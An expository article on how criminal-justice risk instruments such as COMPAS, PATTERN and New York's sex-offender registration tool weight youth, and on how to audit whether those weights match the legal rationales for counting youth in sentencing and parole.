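# Auditing whether risk scores use youth as their stated rationale requires

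## Risk scores, attributions and rationales

A risk instrument is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a person into a score for the chance of a future event, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. Courts, parole boards and correctional agencies across the United States consult these scores when deciding on pretrial detention, sentences, release from prison and terms of supervision. Many instruments score younger people higher because younger people reoffend more often. But much of the law governing these decisions treats youth as a reason for leniency. Besides checking how well a score predicts, an auditor can therefore check whether youth moves it in the direction that the written reasons for the decision require.

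Bucklen, Duwe and Taxman, in *Guidelines for Post-Sentencing Risk Assessment*, trace risk scoring to work that Ernest Burgess published in 1928, though staff still judged risk mostly by professional opinion until the 1970s. A 2024 US Department of Justice report on artificial intelligence in criminal justice concluded that every state now appears to use some form of risk assessment. The department counts these tools as artificial intelligence under a definition broad enough to include ordinary regression, and RAND's *AI Taxonomy* (2026) also lists risk assessment among the uses of AI in criminal justice. Many of the tools are simpler than that label suggests, and often just assign points to a dozen or so facts and add them up.

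### From past cases to a score

Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, call an instrument strictly actuarial if it contains only factors statistically linked to reoffending and produces a numerical estimate of risk. With other tools, an assessor works through a structured set of questions and the result is more qualitative.

To build an actuarial instrument, a developer starts with the records of people whose cases are some years old. For each person, the developer records the instrument's inputs, called items, as they stood on the day of sentence or release. Items include age, prior convictions and age at first arrest. The developer then checks who had a new arrest or conviction within a fixed period, often two years. A regression finds the weights (the points, or the coefficient, by which each item changes the score) that best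 separate the people who reoffended from those who did not. An item gets a large weight if it still helps to tell the two groups apart once the other items are included. The weight does not depend on why the item helps. An early first arrest would get the same weight whether it predicts a later one because of temperament or because the person grew up, and still lives, on a heavily policed street.

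Arrest records are also an imperfect measure of crime. Bucklen and colleagues point out that some criminal record databases include traffic offences and citations, while others hold only felonies and the more serious misdemeanours. The same history can therefore produce different item values, and a different outcome to predict, depending on where it is recorded.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a proprietary assessment from which software computes an adult's risk of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. It has 137 items, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Tool Profile*. Northpointe Inc., which trades as equivant, sells COMPAS to criminal justice agencies in the United States. Agencies have used it before trial in Broward County, Florida, for probation in New York, in parole decisions, and in presentence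 reports, as the Michigan Department of Corrections' *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) describes.

Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives the formula for the violence score but not the values of its weights. The score is a weighted sum of five items. Current age and age at first arrest have negative weights, so being older now or at first arrest lowers the score. The scales for history of violence, vocational and educational problems, and past noncompliance with supervision have positive weights. Northpointe set the size of each weight by how strongly the item was related to new offences against persons in its own study data.

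The raw score is a number such as −1.7, which is hard for a parole board to interpret on its own. The developer therefore ranks the scores of a reference population, called the norm group, and divides the ranking into ten roughly equal parts called deciles. In the composite norm group of 7,381 people in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, raw violence scores run from about −4.1 to 1.9. A score of −2.0 or less falls in deciles 1 to 4, which the guide labels low. Scores above that and up to −1.2 are medium (deciles 5 to 7), and anything higher is high (8 to 10). "High" therefore means a score above those of about 70 per cent of the norm group, whatever share of that group reoffends. The guide notes that if the norm group happens to consist of very violent people, a low decile need not mean a low risk of violence. An agency can choose among eight norm groups, split by sex and by setting (prison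 and parole, jail, probation, or all of them together). Under national guidelines from the Council of State Governments Justice Center, agencies should run a local evaluation to make sure that an instrument suits their own population.

Other instruments, such as the federal prison system's PATTERN, use fixed cut points on the total score instead of deciles. The Bureau of Prisons' *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3* labels a man high risk for general reoffending at 55 points or more, while its *Cut points used when calculating an inmates Risk of Recidivism* starts the same label at 44. A total of 50 is medium on the first list and high on the second. The points behind the totals may also differ between versions, so this does not prove that any particular man changed category, but it does show how much a label depends on the choice of cut points.

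### Items that reflect youth

Youth-linked items include current age, age at the time of the offence, age at first arrest, a juvenile record, and any item that mainly reflects having been young, such as a thin employment history. Deleting "age" from a form therefore does not remove the influence of youth on the score. Stevenson and Slobogin note that the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, a widely used instrument, has no age item but does have items on employment, which probably vary with age.

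Current age improves as a person gets older, but age at first arrest is a static item, meaning one that can never improve. A juvenile record that stays on file is also static. The field's usual terms blur this difference. For example, the Council of State Governments Justice Center's *Risk Assessment Instruments in Correctional Settings* (2013) groups age with sex and criminal history as static factors. The difference matters a good deal to someone serving a long sentence, because only the penalty for current age wears off.

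A small example makes this concrete. The following instrument is invented. No agency uses it and nobody fitted its weights to data, but it has the same general shape as the COMPAS violence formula and a reader can check it by hand:

S = 100 − A − 0.5F + 5P

Here A is current age, F is age at first arrest and P is the number of prior violent convictions. S is a number of points, not a percentage, and a higher S means a higher estimated risk. For example, two parole applicants might both be 40 and have one prior violent conviction each, but one was first arrested at 17 and the other at 35.

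| | First arrest at 17 | First arrest at 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 100 | 100 |
| Current age (−A) | −40 | −40 |
| Age at first arrest (−0.5F) | −8.5 | −17.5 |
| Prior violent convictions (+5P) | +5 | +5 |
| Score S | 56.5 | 47.5 |

The 9-point gap comes entirely from the 18 years between the two first arrests. Since one violent conviction adds 5 points, the early arrest counts for as much as 1.8 violent convictions. The gap will never close, because each birthday takes one point off both scores. At 50, with no new convictions, the man with the early arrest will score 46.5 and the other man 37.5. The man with the early arrest reaches 47.5 at 49, nine years later than the other man.

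### Attribution

The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* contains a similar case, a hypothetical 51-year-old man who was first arrested at 33 and has many arrests for violence. His violence score is in decile 3 because of his current age, his age at first arrest and his clean record under supervision. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, it would be in decile 8. Because both ages change at once and the weights are secret, a reader cannot tell how much of the increase would fade as he grew older and how much would be permanent. In the invented instrument, the same two changes add 34.5 points, 26 from current age and 8.5 from age at first arrest.

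Those last two figures are attributions, numbers for how much one input contributed to a model's output. The simplest way to get an attribution is a counterfactual edit, which means changing one input, holding specified other inputs fixed, and recording how much the score changes. Changing 17 to 35 in the first applicant's file, while keeping his age and conviction the same, lowers S by 9.

An attribution always needs a comparison, and leaving it out easily leads to mistakes. The term −0.5F takes 8.5 points off the first applicant's score compared with a hypothetical person first arrested at age zero, but it raises his score by nine points relative to the man first arrested at 35. Someone reading only the first applicant's column would see the reduction and might conclude that his age at first arrest helped him.

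In a plain sum like S, auditors can read each input's contribution directly from the formula. If inputs interact or the formula is secret, they need more complex methods, such as Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Different methods sometimes give different results. Stevenson and Slobogin, who want judges to see the three most influential factors next to each score, concede that "most influential" can be defined in several ways.

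Stevenson and Slobogin use two imaginary defendants to argue that judges should be told how much a risk score depends on age. James is 18 and charged with marijuana possession. He has a similar charge pending and has missed one court date. Carl is 40 and charged with aggravated assault. He has convictions for armed robbery and for selling cocaine, and has spent two years in prison. Stevenson and Slobogin think it very possible that the two would receive the same COMPAS violence score, James mostly because of his age and Carl mostly because of his record. An attribution would show this difference, which isn't visible in the score alone, but it would not show whether age deserves so much weight as a predictor. Stevenson and Slobogin make the same distinction about their own study of COMPAS, which measured how well each factor explains the score, not how well it predicts reoffending.

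### Rationales and reversed factors

A rationale is the reason a law, policy or manual gives for counting a factor, together with the direction in which the factor should count. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* justifies its two age items by citing earlier research and the company's own, both of which found a strong association between those items and later violence. Under that rationale, a low age at first arrest should raise the score, as it does in the published formula.

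A reversed factor moves the score in the opposite direction from the one its rationale requires. Whether an item is reversed depends on the text it is compared with. Suppose the governing text adopts the US Supreme Court's view that juveniles are less to blame and have better prospects of reform, and requires a parole board to weigh early offending in the applicant's favour. The 9 points in the invented example would be reversed under that text, even though they are consistent with the manual.

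A rationale that concerns blame alone does not seem to make a risk score's weight on youth wrong, because the score estimates danger and leaves blame to the judge. Stevenson and Slobogin accept much of this. They call youth a double-edged sword and allow that it may properly raise a risk estimate while it lowers blame, but they rule out youth adding to blame. This defence of the score is weaker against the Court's other ground, prospects of reform, because those prospects concern a person's future behaviour, which the score claims to estimate. A youth penalty that lasts for life is hard to reconcile with the idea that young offenders are the most likely to change. An auditor therefore has to write down the exact rationale, and whether it governs the weight, the score or the final decision, before measuring anything.

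### Accuracy, equal errors and reasons

Arguments about risk scores often go unresolved because people are answering different questions: whether a score is accurate, whether it errs equally across groups, and whether it uses each factor as the stated rationale requires.

A test of accuracy compares scores with what happened afterwards, so it doesn't require examining the individual items behind a score. The New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services studied 16,303 people who began probation in 2009 and found that re-arrest rates rose with each successive COMPAS decile. Researchers often summarize such results as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The validation studies in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* report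 values between 0.65 and 0.74.

Equal error concerns whether a tool makes mistakes at the same rate for different groups. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* found that the tool misclassified black defendants as a higher risk of violent reoffending twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe disputed the charge of bias, using a different definition of fairness, and both sides' calculations could be correct. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, with 50 re-arrested in one and 20 in the other. Suppose also that in both groups 60 per cent of the people who are re-arrested had been labelled "high", and 60 per cent of the people labelled "high" are re-arrested. The label is then wrong for 20 of the 50 people who are not re-arrested in the first group (40 per cent), and for 8 of 80 in the second (10 per cent). Bucklen and colleagues list six measures of fairness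 and think it unlikely that any instrument can meet them all at once, partly because re-arrest rates differ between groups. A thorough validation will cover individual groups as well as the whole sample. Florida State University's *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (2021), for example, tests predictions of re-arrest for the full Broward County sample and then by sex, age group, race and type of offence.

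Neither sort of test examines the reasons. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that the debate over definitions of fairness has stalled and that transparency is the more pressing need, so that defendants and the public can check how a score is calculated. An open formula makes the question about reasons easier to answer, but does not answer it. Anyone can see the −0.5 in the invented instrument, but whether a negative weight belongs there depends on a text outside the formula.

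Suppose that an early first arrest does predict re-arrest, and that the errors of S are equal across racial groups. The instrument then passes tests of accuracy and equal error, and would probably predict slightly worse without F. But it would still score the first applicant 9 points above the second when both are 70, so a board instructed to count early offending in his favour would be using a score that counts it against him. Reversing the sign of the F term would make the weight consistent with the instruction, but the score would predict less well.

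## What youth is meant to count for in sentencing and parole

American law takes a person's youth into account for two main reasons, which support opposite outcomes. The first is that young people are less to blame for their crimes and more likely to change, which calls for leniency. The second is that they are more likely to commit further crimes, which can justify holding or supervising them for longer. Both reasons appear in statutes and regulations, sometimes in the same state.

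### Less blame and more capacity for change

Leniency for the young is an old practice, and every state has a juvenile court to keep most young offenders out of the adult system. The US Supreme Court made part of that practice constitutional law in a series of cases on the harshest punishments. *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) barred the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18. *Graham v. Florida* (2010) barred life without parole for juveniles convicted of offences other than homicide, and *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) barred mandatory life without parole for any crime committed before 18. *Montgomery v. Louisiana* (2016) applied *Miller* to people already serving such sentences.

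The Court gave two main reasons. Juveniles are immature, reckless and impulsive, which makes them less culpable than adults who commit the same crime. Their characters are also still forming, so even a terrible crime is weak evidence that a juvenile will always be dangerous. Justice Kagan's opinion in *Miller* summarizes them as "diminished culpability and greater prospects for reform". The second reason gives parole boards a role, because *Graham* requires states to give the juveniles it covers a meaningful opportunity to win release by showing that they have matured.

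"Greater prospects for reform" is a claim about how much a person changes, which is different from how dangerous he is at a given time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a man who offends at 17 has a 60 per cent chance of another violent crime at that age and a 20 per cent chance at 45, while a man who offends at 35 has a 30 per cent chance at that age and a 15 per cent chance at 45. The first man has changed far more, but he is still the riskier at 45. A score that ranks him higher at that age is therefore not by itself inconsistent with the Court's claim.

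The Court's claim suggests that his score should fall further as he ages. The invented instrument S could not do this with any choice of weights, because in a plain sum a given birthday changes everyone's score by the same amount. The developer would have to add a term that makes scores drop faster with age for people who started early.

In *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a judge who has discretion over the sentence need not make a separate finding that a juvenile is permanently incorrigible before sentencing him to life without parole. The Constitution requires that the judge be able to consider youth, but it does not specify how much weight youth must carry. An auditor looking for a definite instruction about youth is therefore more likely to find it in a statute or a parole rule than in these cases.

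The cases also apply only to people under 18, though Stevenson and Slobogin argue that the reasoning behind them extends to young adults. The law is often more generous than the Court requires. Most death penalty statutes treated young adulthood as a mitigating factor well before *Roper*, and a number of states have "youthful offender" provisions for people under 21 or 25 whom they try as adults.

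### Youth as a sign of danger

The argument for counting youth against someone starts from the same traits. Young people tend to be more impulsive, more willing to take risks and more easily led by their friends, and they usually have less to lose. The Supreme Court has often said that juveniles are harder to deter, as a reason for leniency, since the threat of a long sentence does little good if the person ignores it. But someone who ignores the threat of punishment is also more likely to offend. If the purpose of prison is incapacitation, which means preventing crimes against the public by locking people up, it makes some sense to hold young offenders through the years when they would commit the most crimes.

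Judges seem to follow both lines of thought. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review by Jaejong Wu and Cassia Spohn of about 60 studies of age and sentence length. In 57 per cent of the studies younger offenders received longer sentences, in 40 per cent older offenders did, and in the rest there was no relationship. Federal courts were more likely than state courts to treat youth as mitigating. Wu and Spohn add that such differences between courts were smaller in studies that controlled better for other variables, so some of the disagreement may come from how the studies were done rather than from the judges.

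Whether youth may aggravate a sentence depends partly on what the sentence is for. Stevenson and Slobogin think that counting youth against a defendant may be impermissible in a system that punishes mainly according to blame. Most systems mix blame with deterrence, reform and the prevention of further crime, and Stevenson and Slobogin accept that a judge in such a system might properly count youth both for and against a defendant. For example, a judge might decide that a young man's wish to please his friends makes him somewhat more dangerous, but that community supervision can manage this risk and his unformed character calls for a lighter sentence.

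### A factor that cuts both ways

The double-edged sword problem came up first with mental illness and intellectual disability, mostly in death penalty cases. In *Zant v. Stephens* (1983), the Supreme Court noted with approval that Georgia had not labelled as "aggravating" anything that should count towards a lesser penalty, and gave the defendant's mental illness as a possible example. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Court exempted people with intellectual disability from the death penalty, partly because jurors might otherwise treat the disability as a sign of future danger.

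Stevenson and Slobogin say that one could read these cases together with *Roper* to mean that youth should never count as an aggravating factor, but that there are arguments against this and the issue is unresolved. The reading seems hard to justify for ordinary parole and bail decisions, because both cases concerned the death penalty and the comment in *Zant* was about a label that Georgia had not used.

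The trial court in *Huckaby v. Florida* (1977) made a narrower and clearer mistake: it in effect used the same mental illness to make Huckaby both less and more blameworthy. The court accepted that he had been seriously ill at the time of a murder, which reduced his blame under Florida law. It sentenced him to death anyway, partly because the murder was heinous, which increased his blame under the same law. The Florida Supreme Court did not dispute that the murder was gruesome. But as far as the record showed, the gruesomeness was a direct result of the illness, and the court reversed the death sentence.

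A factor can lower blame and raise risk without any such contradiction. A brain injury can remove a man's self-control through no fault of his own and make him more likely to hit someone. Youth can do the same, but it cannot properly add to blame, because everyone passes through it and nobody chooses it.

Stevenson and Slobogin worry that risk scores may lead judges to repeat the *Huckaby* mistake without anyone noticing. A label such as "high risk of violence" sounds like a judgment of character. A judge who reads it that way will blame an 18-year-old more because he is 18, even if the instrument weights every predictor soundly.

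### What parole rules require

Parole rules are often more specific than the constitutional cases. A California statute in force since 2014 requires the parole board to give "great weight" to the diminished culpability and "hallmark features" of youth, and to the prisoner's later growth and maturity. It now covers most people who committed their crimes at 25 or younger. Maryland and North Carolina settled lawsuits over parole for people sentenced as juveniles, in 2021 and 2025 respectively.

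New York has changed its approach gradually, mostly under pressure from the courts. It has not sentenced juveniles to life without parole, but it has many juvenile lifers, people serving life sentences for crimes they committed before age 18. Under sentences such as 20 years to life, the parole board decides whether they are ever released. Critics told the Amsterdam News (2017) that the lack of life without parole made little difference if the board routinely refused to release such people. In *Hawkins v New York State Dept. of Corr. & Community Supervision* (2016), the New York Appellate Division found that the board had not given a meaningful opportunity for release to a man it had denied parole for a homicide he committed as a juvenile. The board changed its procedures immediately and put the change into a regulation in September 2017.

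That regulation, *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 9 § 8002.2*, requires the board to "consider" the diminished culpability of youth and the person's growth and maturity since the crime. This is a weak requirement, because the board can consider these factors and then give them no weight. In 2018, lawyers for the state's hundreds of juvenile lifers brought a class action. According to Radio Catskill, they argue that the board often holds these prisoners far beyond their minimum terms and that its decisions violate the Supreme Court's rulings.

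Gavin (2025) reported in *State Parole Board Would Consider Brain Development in Release of Minors* that the board voted unanimously in July 2025 to propose a new rule. The board maintained that its existing practice was lawful, but after talks with the plaintiffs it agreed that it had the power to make the changes they wanted. The Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law (2025) at New York University reprinted the proposal with its own suggested edits. In the board's wording, the rule covers people serving sentences with a maximum of life for crimes committed before they turned 18, and the board "shall place great weight" on three characteristics that closely match California's list.

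The proposal also defines "great weight", which makes it more useful to an auditor than the 2017 text. Board members would have to take youth into account when they evaluate every factor, including earlier trouble with the law and behaviour in prison. They would then have to weigh the applicable characteristics of youth "in favor of release". This sets the direction of youth's effect but not its size, so an auditor can test only the direction against the rule. The proposal also rules out any presumption of release, and the board could still refuse parole after giving youth great weight, so a single refusal would not show whether the board had complied.

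Some of the characteristics on the proposal's list make young people more likely to offend, including impulsivity, recklessness, susceptibility to pressure from friends and family, and weaker response to deterrence. The board can count them in favour of a man of 45 because he had them at 17 and has probably outgrown them. This reasoning works less well for someone who is still young when he comes up for parole. The Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law gives the example of a person serving nine years to life who first sees the board at 26 or younger. A rule that rewards growth could count against him simply because he is still maturing, and the Center asked the board to add wording that prevents this.

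The Center also wanted the board to drop remorse, insight and maturity of judgement from its list of evidence of growth. It called these ideas amorphous and said the legislature had sought more objective evidence of rehabilitation in 2011 by requiring the board to consider "risks-and-needs principles". But a risk score can look objective and still include a penalty for having been arrested young. The proposal does not mention scores by name, but its definition covers every applicable factor, so a board member who relied on such a score would presumably have to allow for youth when reading it.

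Opponents of the proposal see it as a danger to the public. In the New York State Senate's *Senators Rolison, Murray Urge Parole Board to Reject Rule Change*, two Republican members of the committee on crime and correction objected that the board would have to give more weight to age and brain development in cases of violent crime. This is the second rationale again, but it is weaker here than at sentencing because the prisoners have served their minimum terms, often decades long, and many are well past the ages at which people commit most crimes.

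The New York State Department of State's *New York State Register* (2026) still listed the rule as pending on 18 March 2026. The proposal lapses if the agency has not acted by 13 August, when the notice is due to expire. The 2017 wording applies unless the board adopted the new one, so anyone auditing parole decisions in New York should check which text was in force on the date of each decision.

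Virginia's newer law of this kind took effect on 1 July 2026. All Virginia News' *Juvenile criteria, age and health* (2026) describes two decisions under it that September. The board voted 4–0 to grant parole to a 45-year-old man serving 30 years for robbing a post office in 1997, and all four members cited his age at the time of the crime. It refused parole to the other man, and three members cited his conviction for a new crime in prison. The first man also had a conviction from prison, for possessing drugs in 2000. The board had refused him parole in 2023, partly because of that conviction and his disciplinary record, but by September 2026 he had gone about six years without an infraction. It is hard to tell from these decisions how much the new law contributed.

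The median age of the 85 people whose cases the Virginia board decided that month was 65, and many of them qualified for a separate form of release for older prisoners. So the state treats both old age now and youth at the time of the crime as reasons for release. A typical risk instrument also counts old age in a person's favor, but it counts having started offending young against them.

### The ten points in *People v. Carnegie*

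New York's highest court dealt with an instrument of this kind on 28 May 2026. The state's Sex Offender Registration Act requires a separate body, the Board of Examiners of Sex Offenders, to assess the risk that a person convicted of a sex crime will offend again. The board's instrument assigns points for fifteen factors, and the total puts the person in one of three levels. People at level one register every year for 20 years, and people at levels two and three register for life. Those at level three must also confirm their address with the local police every 90 days. Factor 8 adds 10 points if the person committed their first sex crime at age 20 or younger.

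Two men challenged their levels. Elijah Carnegie, who committed a rape at 19, had 85 points, which put him at level two. Anthony Dockery, who attacked two women at 18 and served a long sentence, had 125 points, which put him at level three. Each asked for a "downward departure", a lower level than the points indicate, and submitted research suggesting that people who commit sex crimes when young are less likely to do so again. A court can grant a departure only for a mitigating factor that the instrument has not adequately taken into account. The person must then prove that the factor is present in his case, and the court decides whether it justifies a lower level.

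The request failed at the first step. Judge Garcia wrote in *The People v. Elijah Carnegie* that the instrument already counts youth as an aggravating factor, so a court cannot also count it as a mitigating one. The legislature had told the board to consider criminal history "indicative of high risk of repeat offense", and had listed age at the first sex offence as part of that history. The board's guidelines justify the 10 points on the ground that people who offend young "are more prone to reoffend". In Garcia's view, the two men disagreed with the policy itself, which was a matter for the legislature and the board, and were not pointing to anything particular about their cases that the instrument had missed.

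The men also relied on family support, and Carnegie on his steady job. The court ruled that the lower courts were wrong to say the instrument already covered these factors, but the men still lost because the lower courts had also found that they had not proved their case. The guidelines also mention advanced age, as a condition that reduces risk, among the possible grounds for a departure. A man in Dockery's position may therefore one day be able to argue for a departure because he is too old to be dangerous, but not because he was very young at the time.

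Whether youth adds or subtracts 10 points matters more to these two men than whether it counts at all. Under the guidelines, level two begins above 70 points and level three at 110. Without factor 8, Carnegie would have 75 points and Dockery 115, and neither man's level would change. If youth took 10 points off, Carnegie would have 65 points and Dockery 105, and each would drop a level. For someone with a total of 75 or 80, the 10 points added for youth are enough to extend registration from 20 years to life.

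No judge dissented, but Judge Halligan wrote a concurrence, joined by Chief Judge Wilson and Judge Rivera, about the evidence behind factor 8. The 1996 guidelines cite four papers from the 1980s and early 1990s in support of the factor. One remarked that researchers had paid "scant attention" to adolescents who commit sexual assaults. Another included six adolescents. A third reported that adolescents commit a substantial share of sexual offences but had no data on how many of them do so again. The board said at the time that it had tested its criteria and that a panel of experts had reviewed them. It revised the guidelines in 2006 without changing the scoring, and Halligan found no sign that it had reexamined factor 8.

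There is much more research now. Halligan listed these findings among others:

| Study | Who it covered | Sexual reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Vandiver (2006) | 300 young male sex offenders | 4.3 per cent, in adulthood |
| Zimring and colleagues (2007) | Juvenile sex offenders within a sample of more than 27,000 people | About 10 per cent in the first eight years of adulthood |
| Caldwell (2016) | More than 33,000 juvenile cases in 106 studies | 4.92 per cent on average over five years |
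| Lussier and colleagues (2023) | Young people in 158 studies spanning 80 years | 7 to 9 per cent |

These figures are strong evidence that few juveniles who commit a sex crime go on to commit another, but weaker evidence against factor 8, which is based on the claim that people who start young are more likely to reoffend than people who start later. That claim could still be true if older offenders reoffend at an even lower rate. Halligan also cited more direct evidence, a 2017 Department of Justice report which concluded that juveniles generally reoffend at lower rates than adults. However, the research she cited is mostly about juveniles, while Carnegie was 19 and Dockery 18, and factor 8 applies up to age 20. The best test would compare New York registrants who started at 20 or younger with those who started later but have similar scores on the other fourteen factors.

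Factor 8 would pass an audit that compared it only with its written rationale. Under that rationale, youth should raise the score, and it does, so factor 8 is not a reversed factor. But the rationale itself may be wrong, since it rests on a handful of papers more than 30 years old. An audit should therefore record the evidence an agency gives for a rationale, and the date of that evidence, separately from whether the item follows the rationale.

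It also helps to record who chose the direction. Halligan noted in a footnote that the legislature told the board to consider age at the first sex offence but did not specify which ages, if any, carry a higher risk. On that reading, the board chose both the cut-off at 20 and the direction, so it could change factor 8 without a new statute. Halligan suggested that the board might wish to revisit the matter.

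### Conflicting policies

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, searched statutes, regulations and court decisions for rules on which factors a risk instrument may use. They found broad agreement that race should be excluded, but no such agreement about age. Regulations in Pennsylvania and California list age as a risk factor, while comparable regulations in Illinois and Oregon do not. Yet California also requires its parole board to give great weight to youth in a prisoner's favour.

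Nguyen and colleagues use New York as an example of a conflict within one jurisdiction. The state's registration statute requires an assessment to take account of age at the first sex offence. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), however, a federal court let an expert inspect COMPAS data to help prisoners support their claim that the tool punishes juvenile offenders for their youth. Nguyen and colleagues read this as an implicit stance against using age. That seems to go too far, because the court could let the prisoners look for evidence without agreeing with their claim.

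The conflict between New York's two boards is more definite. If a man were serving a maximum of life for a sex crime he committed at 17, the proposed parole rule would require the parole board to weigh his youth in favour of release. If the board released him, the registration instrument would add 10 points for the same fact. The two policies are consistent on blame, since registration is about risk. They are much harder to reconcile on the capacity for change, because the parole board would treat his youth as a reason to expect that he has changed, while the registration board would treat it as a reason to expect another crime.

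Courts are unlikely to use the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection to remove such conflicts. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, a government that treats people differently by race has to show that it is using the least restrictive means to a compelling end, but for age it only needs a rational connection to a legitimate interest. A link between youth and reoffending would probably be enough, even if the studies behind it are old. Legislatures and agencies therefore largely decide whether youth counts for or against a person, and two agencies in the same state can choose differently.

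## How parole and sentencing instruments score youth

An instrument's points determine how much youth counts and for how long. Under PATTERN, the federal prison system's tool, a man under 26 gets 35 more points than a man over 60 with the same record, but he loses those points as he ages. Ohio's pretrial tool adds only one point for an early first arrest, and that point is permanent.

### PATTERN

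The First Step Act of 2018 required a risk assessment for federal prisoners, and the Justice Department built PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) in response. Federal law has largely abolished parole, so PATTERN affects release through time credits. Prisoners with eligible offences earn up to 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes, and those at minimum or low risk can earn another five.

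The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) contains the full scoring guide for version 1.3, which the Justice Department adopted in April 2022. Each prisoner gets one score for general reoffending, meaning any new arrest (apart from most traffic offences) or return to federal custody within three years, and another for a violent arrest. The higher of the two resulting risk levels becomes the prisoner's overall level, according to the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *FSA Training Plan*. Men and women have separate scales.

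On the men's general score, current age adds 35 points under 26, 28 points at 26 to 29, 21 at 30 to 40, 14 at 41 to 50, 7 at 51 to 60, and nothing after that. On the violence score the steps are 20, 16, 12, 8, 4 and 0. Suppose a man has a current conviction for a violent offence, which adds 5 points to the first score and 7 to the second, and every other item is zero:

| Age | General score | Violence score | Overall level |
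|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 27 | Medium |
| 26 | 33 | 23 | Low |
| 45 | 19 | 15 | Low |
| 61 | 5 | 7 | Minimum |

Turning 26 by itself moves him from medium to low risk, which would let him earn credits faster if his offence is eligible. The birthday takes 7 points off his general score, while completing three programmes would take off 6. It also takes 4 points off his violence score, the same as completing eleven or more programmes.

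PATTERN therefore adds many points for youth, but takes them away as a man ages. Points for some parts of his record also fall over time. Serious violence within the past five years adds 14 points to the violence score, but only 4 once it is more than 15 years old. Because the score is a simple sum, the points for age fall by the same amount for everyone, including a man who offended at 17.

Version 1.3 still appears to be in use. In a 2025 decision, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland described a tool with 15 variables, the same number as in the scoring guide. The Bureau of Prisons has published two sets of cut points, and the current set starts "high" at 55 for men's general reoffending. NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, dates that set to May 2022.

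### Points in other instruments

The table compares PATTERN with other instruments, including some pretrial tools that use the same kinds of items. The points for the Ohio and Colorado tools come from their original pretrial versions, so an auditor should check which version an agency used on the date of a decision.

| Instrument | Decision | Youth-linked item | Points | What else earns about the same | Does it fade? |
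|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATTERN 1.3, men, general | Federal time credits | Under 26 now | 35 of 109 | 10–12 criminal history points (32) | Yes |
| PATTERN 1.3, men, violence | Federal time credits | Under 26 now | 20 of 71 | Nothing: the next largest item gives 15 | Yes |
| PATTERN 1.3, women, general | Federal time credits | Under 26 now | 30 of 102 | 10–12 criminal history points (32) | Yes |
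| PATTERN 1.3, women, violence | Federal time credits | Under 26 now | 5 of 30 | 13 or more criminal history points (5) | Yes |
| Public Safety Assessment, new arrest | Pretrial release | 22 or younger at arrest | 2 of 13 | Three or more prior violent convictions | Yes |
| Salient Factor Score | Federal parole under older sentences | 19 or younger at the offence | Forgoes 3 of 10 | Four or more prior convictions | No |
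| Ohio Risk Assessment System (ORAS), pretrial tool | Pretrial release | First arrest before 33 | 1 of 9 | Three or more prior jail terms | No |
| Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool | Pretrial release | First arrest at 19 or younger | 15 | More than a past prison sentence (10) | No |
| LS/CMI | Parole in Massachusetts, among other uses | Arrest before 16 | 1 | Any other item the assessor marks | No |
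| COMPAS, violence | Pretrial, probation, parole | Current age; age at first arrest | Weights unpublished | Unknown | Only current age |
| TIGER | Parole eligibility in Louisiana | Age at first arrest | Unpublished | Unknown | No |

Raw points can't be compared between instruments, since one point out of 9 can matter more than several out of 109. The column of equivalents is more useful. On the Public Safety Assessment's new-arrest scale, for example, a 22-year-old with no record gets as many points for his age as a 40-year-old gets for three violent convictions.

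### Items that never fade

At sentencing, it makes little difference whether an instrument uses age at the offence or current age, because the two are usually close. Virginia's instrument for drug and property offenders uses age at the offence, along with sex, type of offence and prior felonies. *Young and Dangerous*, a comment in the Michigan Law Review, explains that people with 38 points or fewer are recommended for an alternative to prison, and those with 39 or more are not. Adding a few points for youth can therefore determine whether a judge sees that recommendation, but the points at least reflect roughly how old the person is at sentencing.

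By the time of a parole hearing, a prisoner's age at the offence may be decades out of date. The clearest example is the Salient Factor Score, which the US Parole Commission developed for federal prisoners and which still matters to people whose crimes predate the abolition of federal parole in 1987. It runs from 0 to 10, and higher is better. The age item gives 3 points to someone who was 26 or older at the offence and had no more than three earlier commitments to custody. Someone who was 19 or younger gets none, so a man who committed his crime at 17 will still have none at 60. The score adds a point for older offenders, but only if they were at least 41 when the current offence began. Juvenile adjudications also count as prior convictions.

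New York's registration instrument and the COMPAS item for age at first arrest work in the same way.

Like its predecessor, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, the LS/CMI (Level of Service/Case Management Inventory) has no item for current age, so getting older does not by itself lower the score. The Massachusetts Parole Board has licensed it since 2013, according to *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center*, which the privacy group EPIC filed in support of Jose Rodriguez, a juvenile lifer. The developers used a sample of about 160,000 young and adult offenders, roughly 100,000 of them from Canada. EPIC argued that juvenile lifers differ from this group because they are usually much older than other prisoners when they become eligible for parole, and because items such as marital status mean little for people who have spent their whole adult lives in prison.

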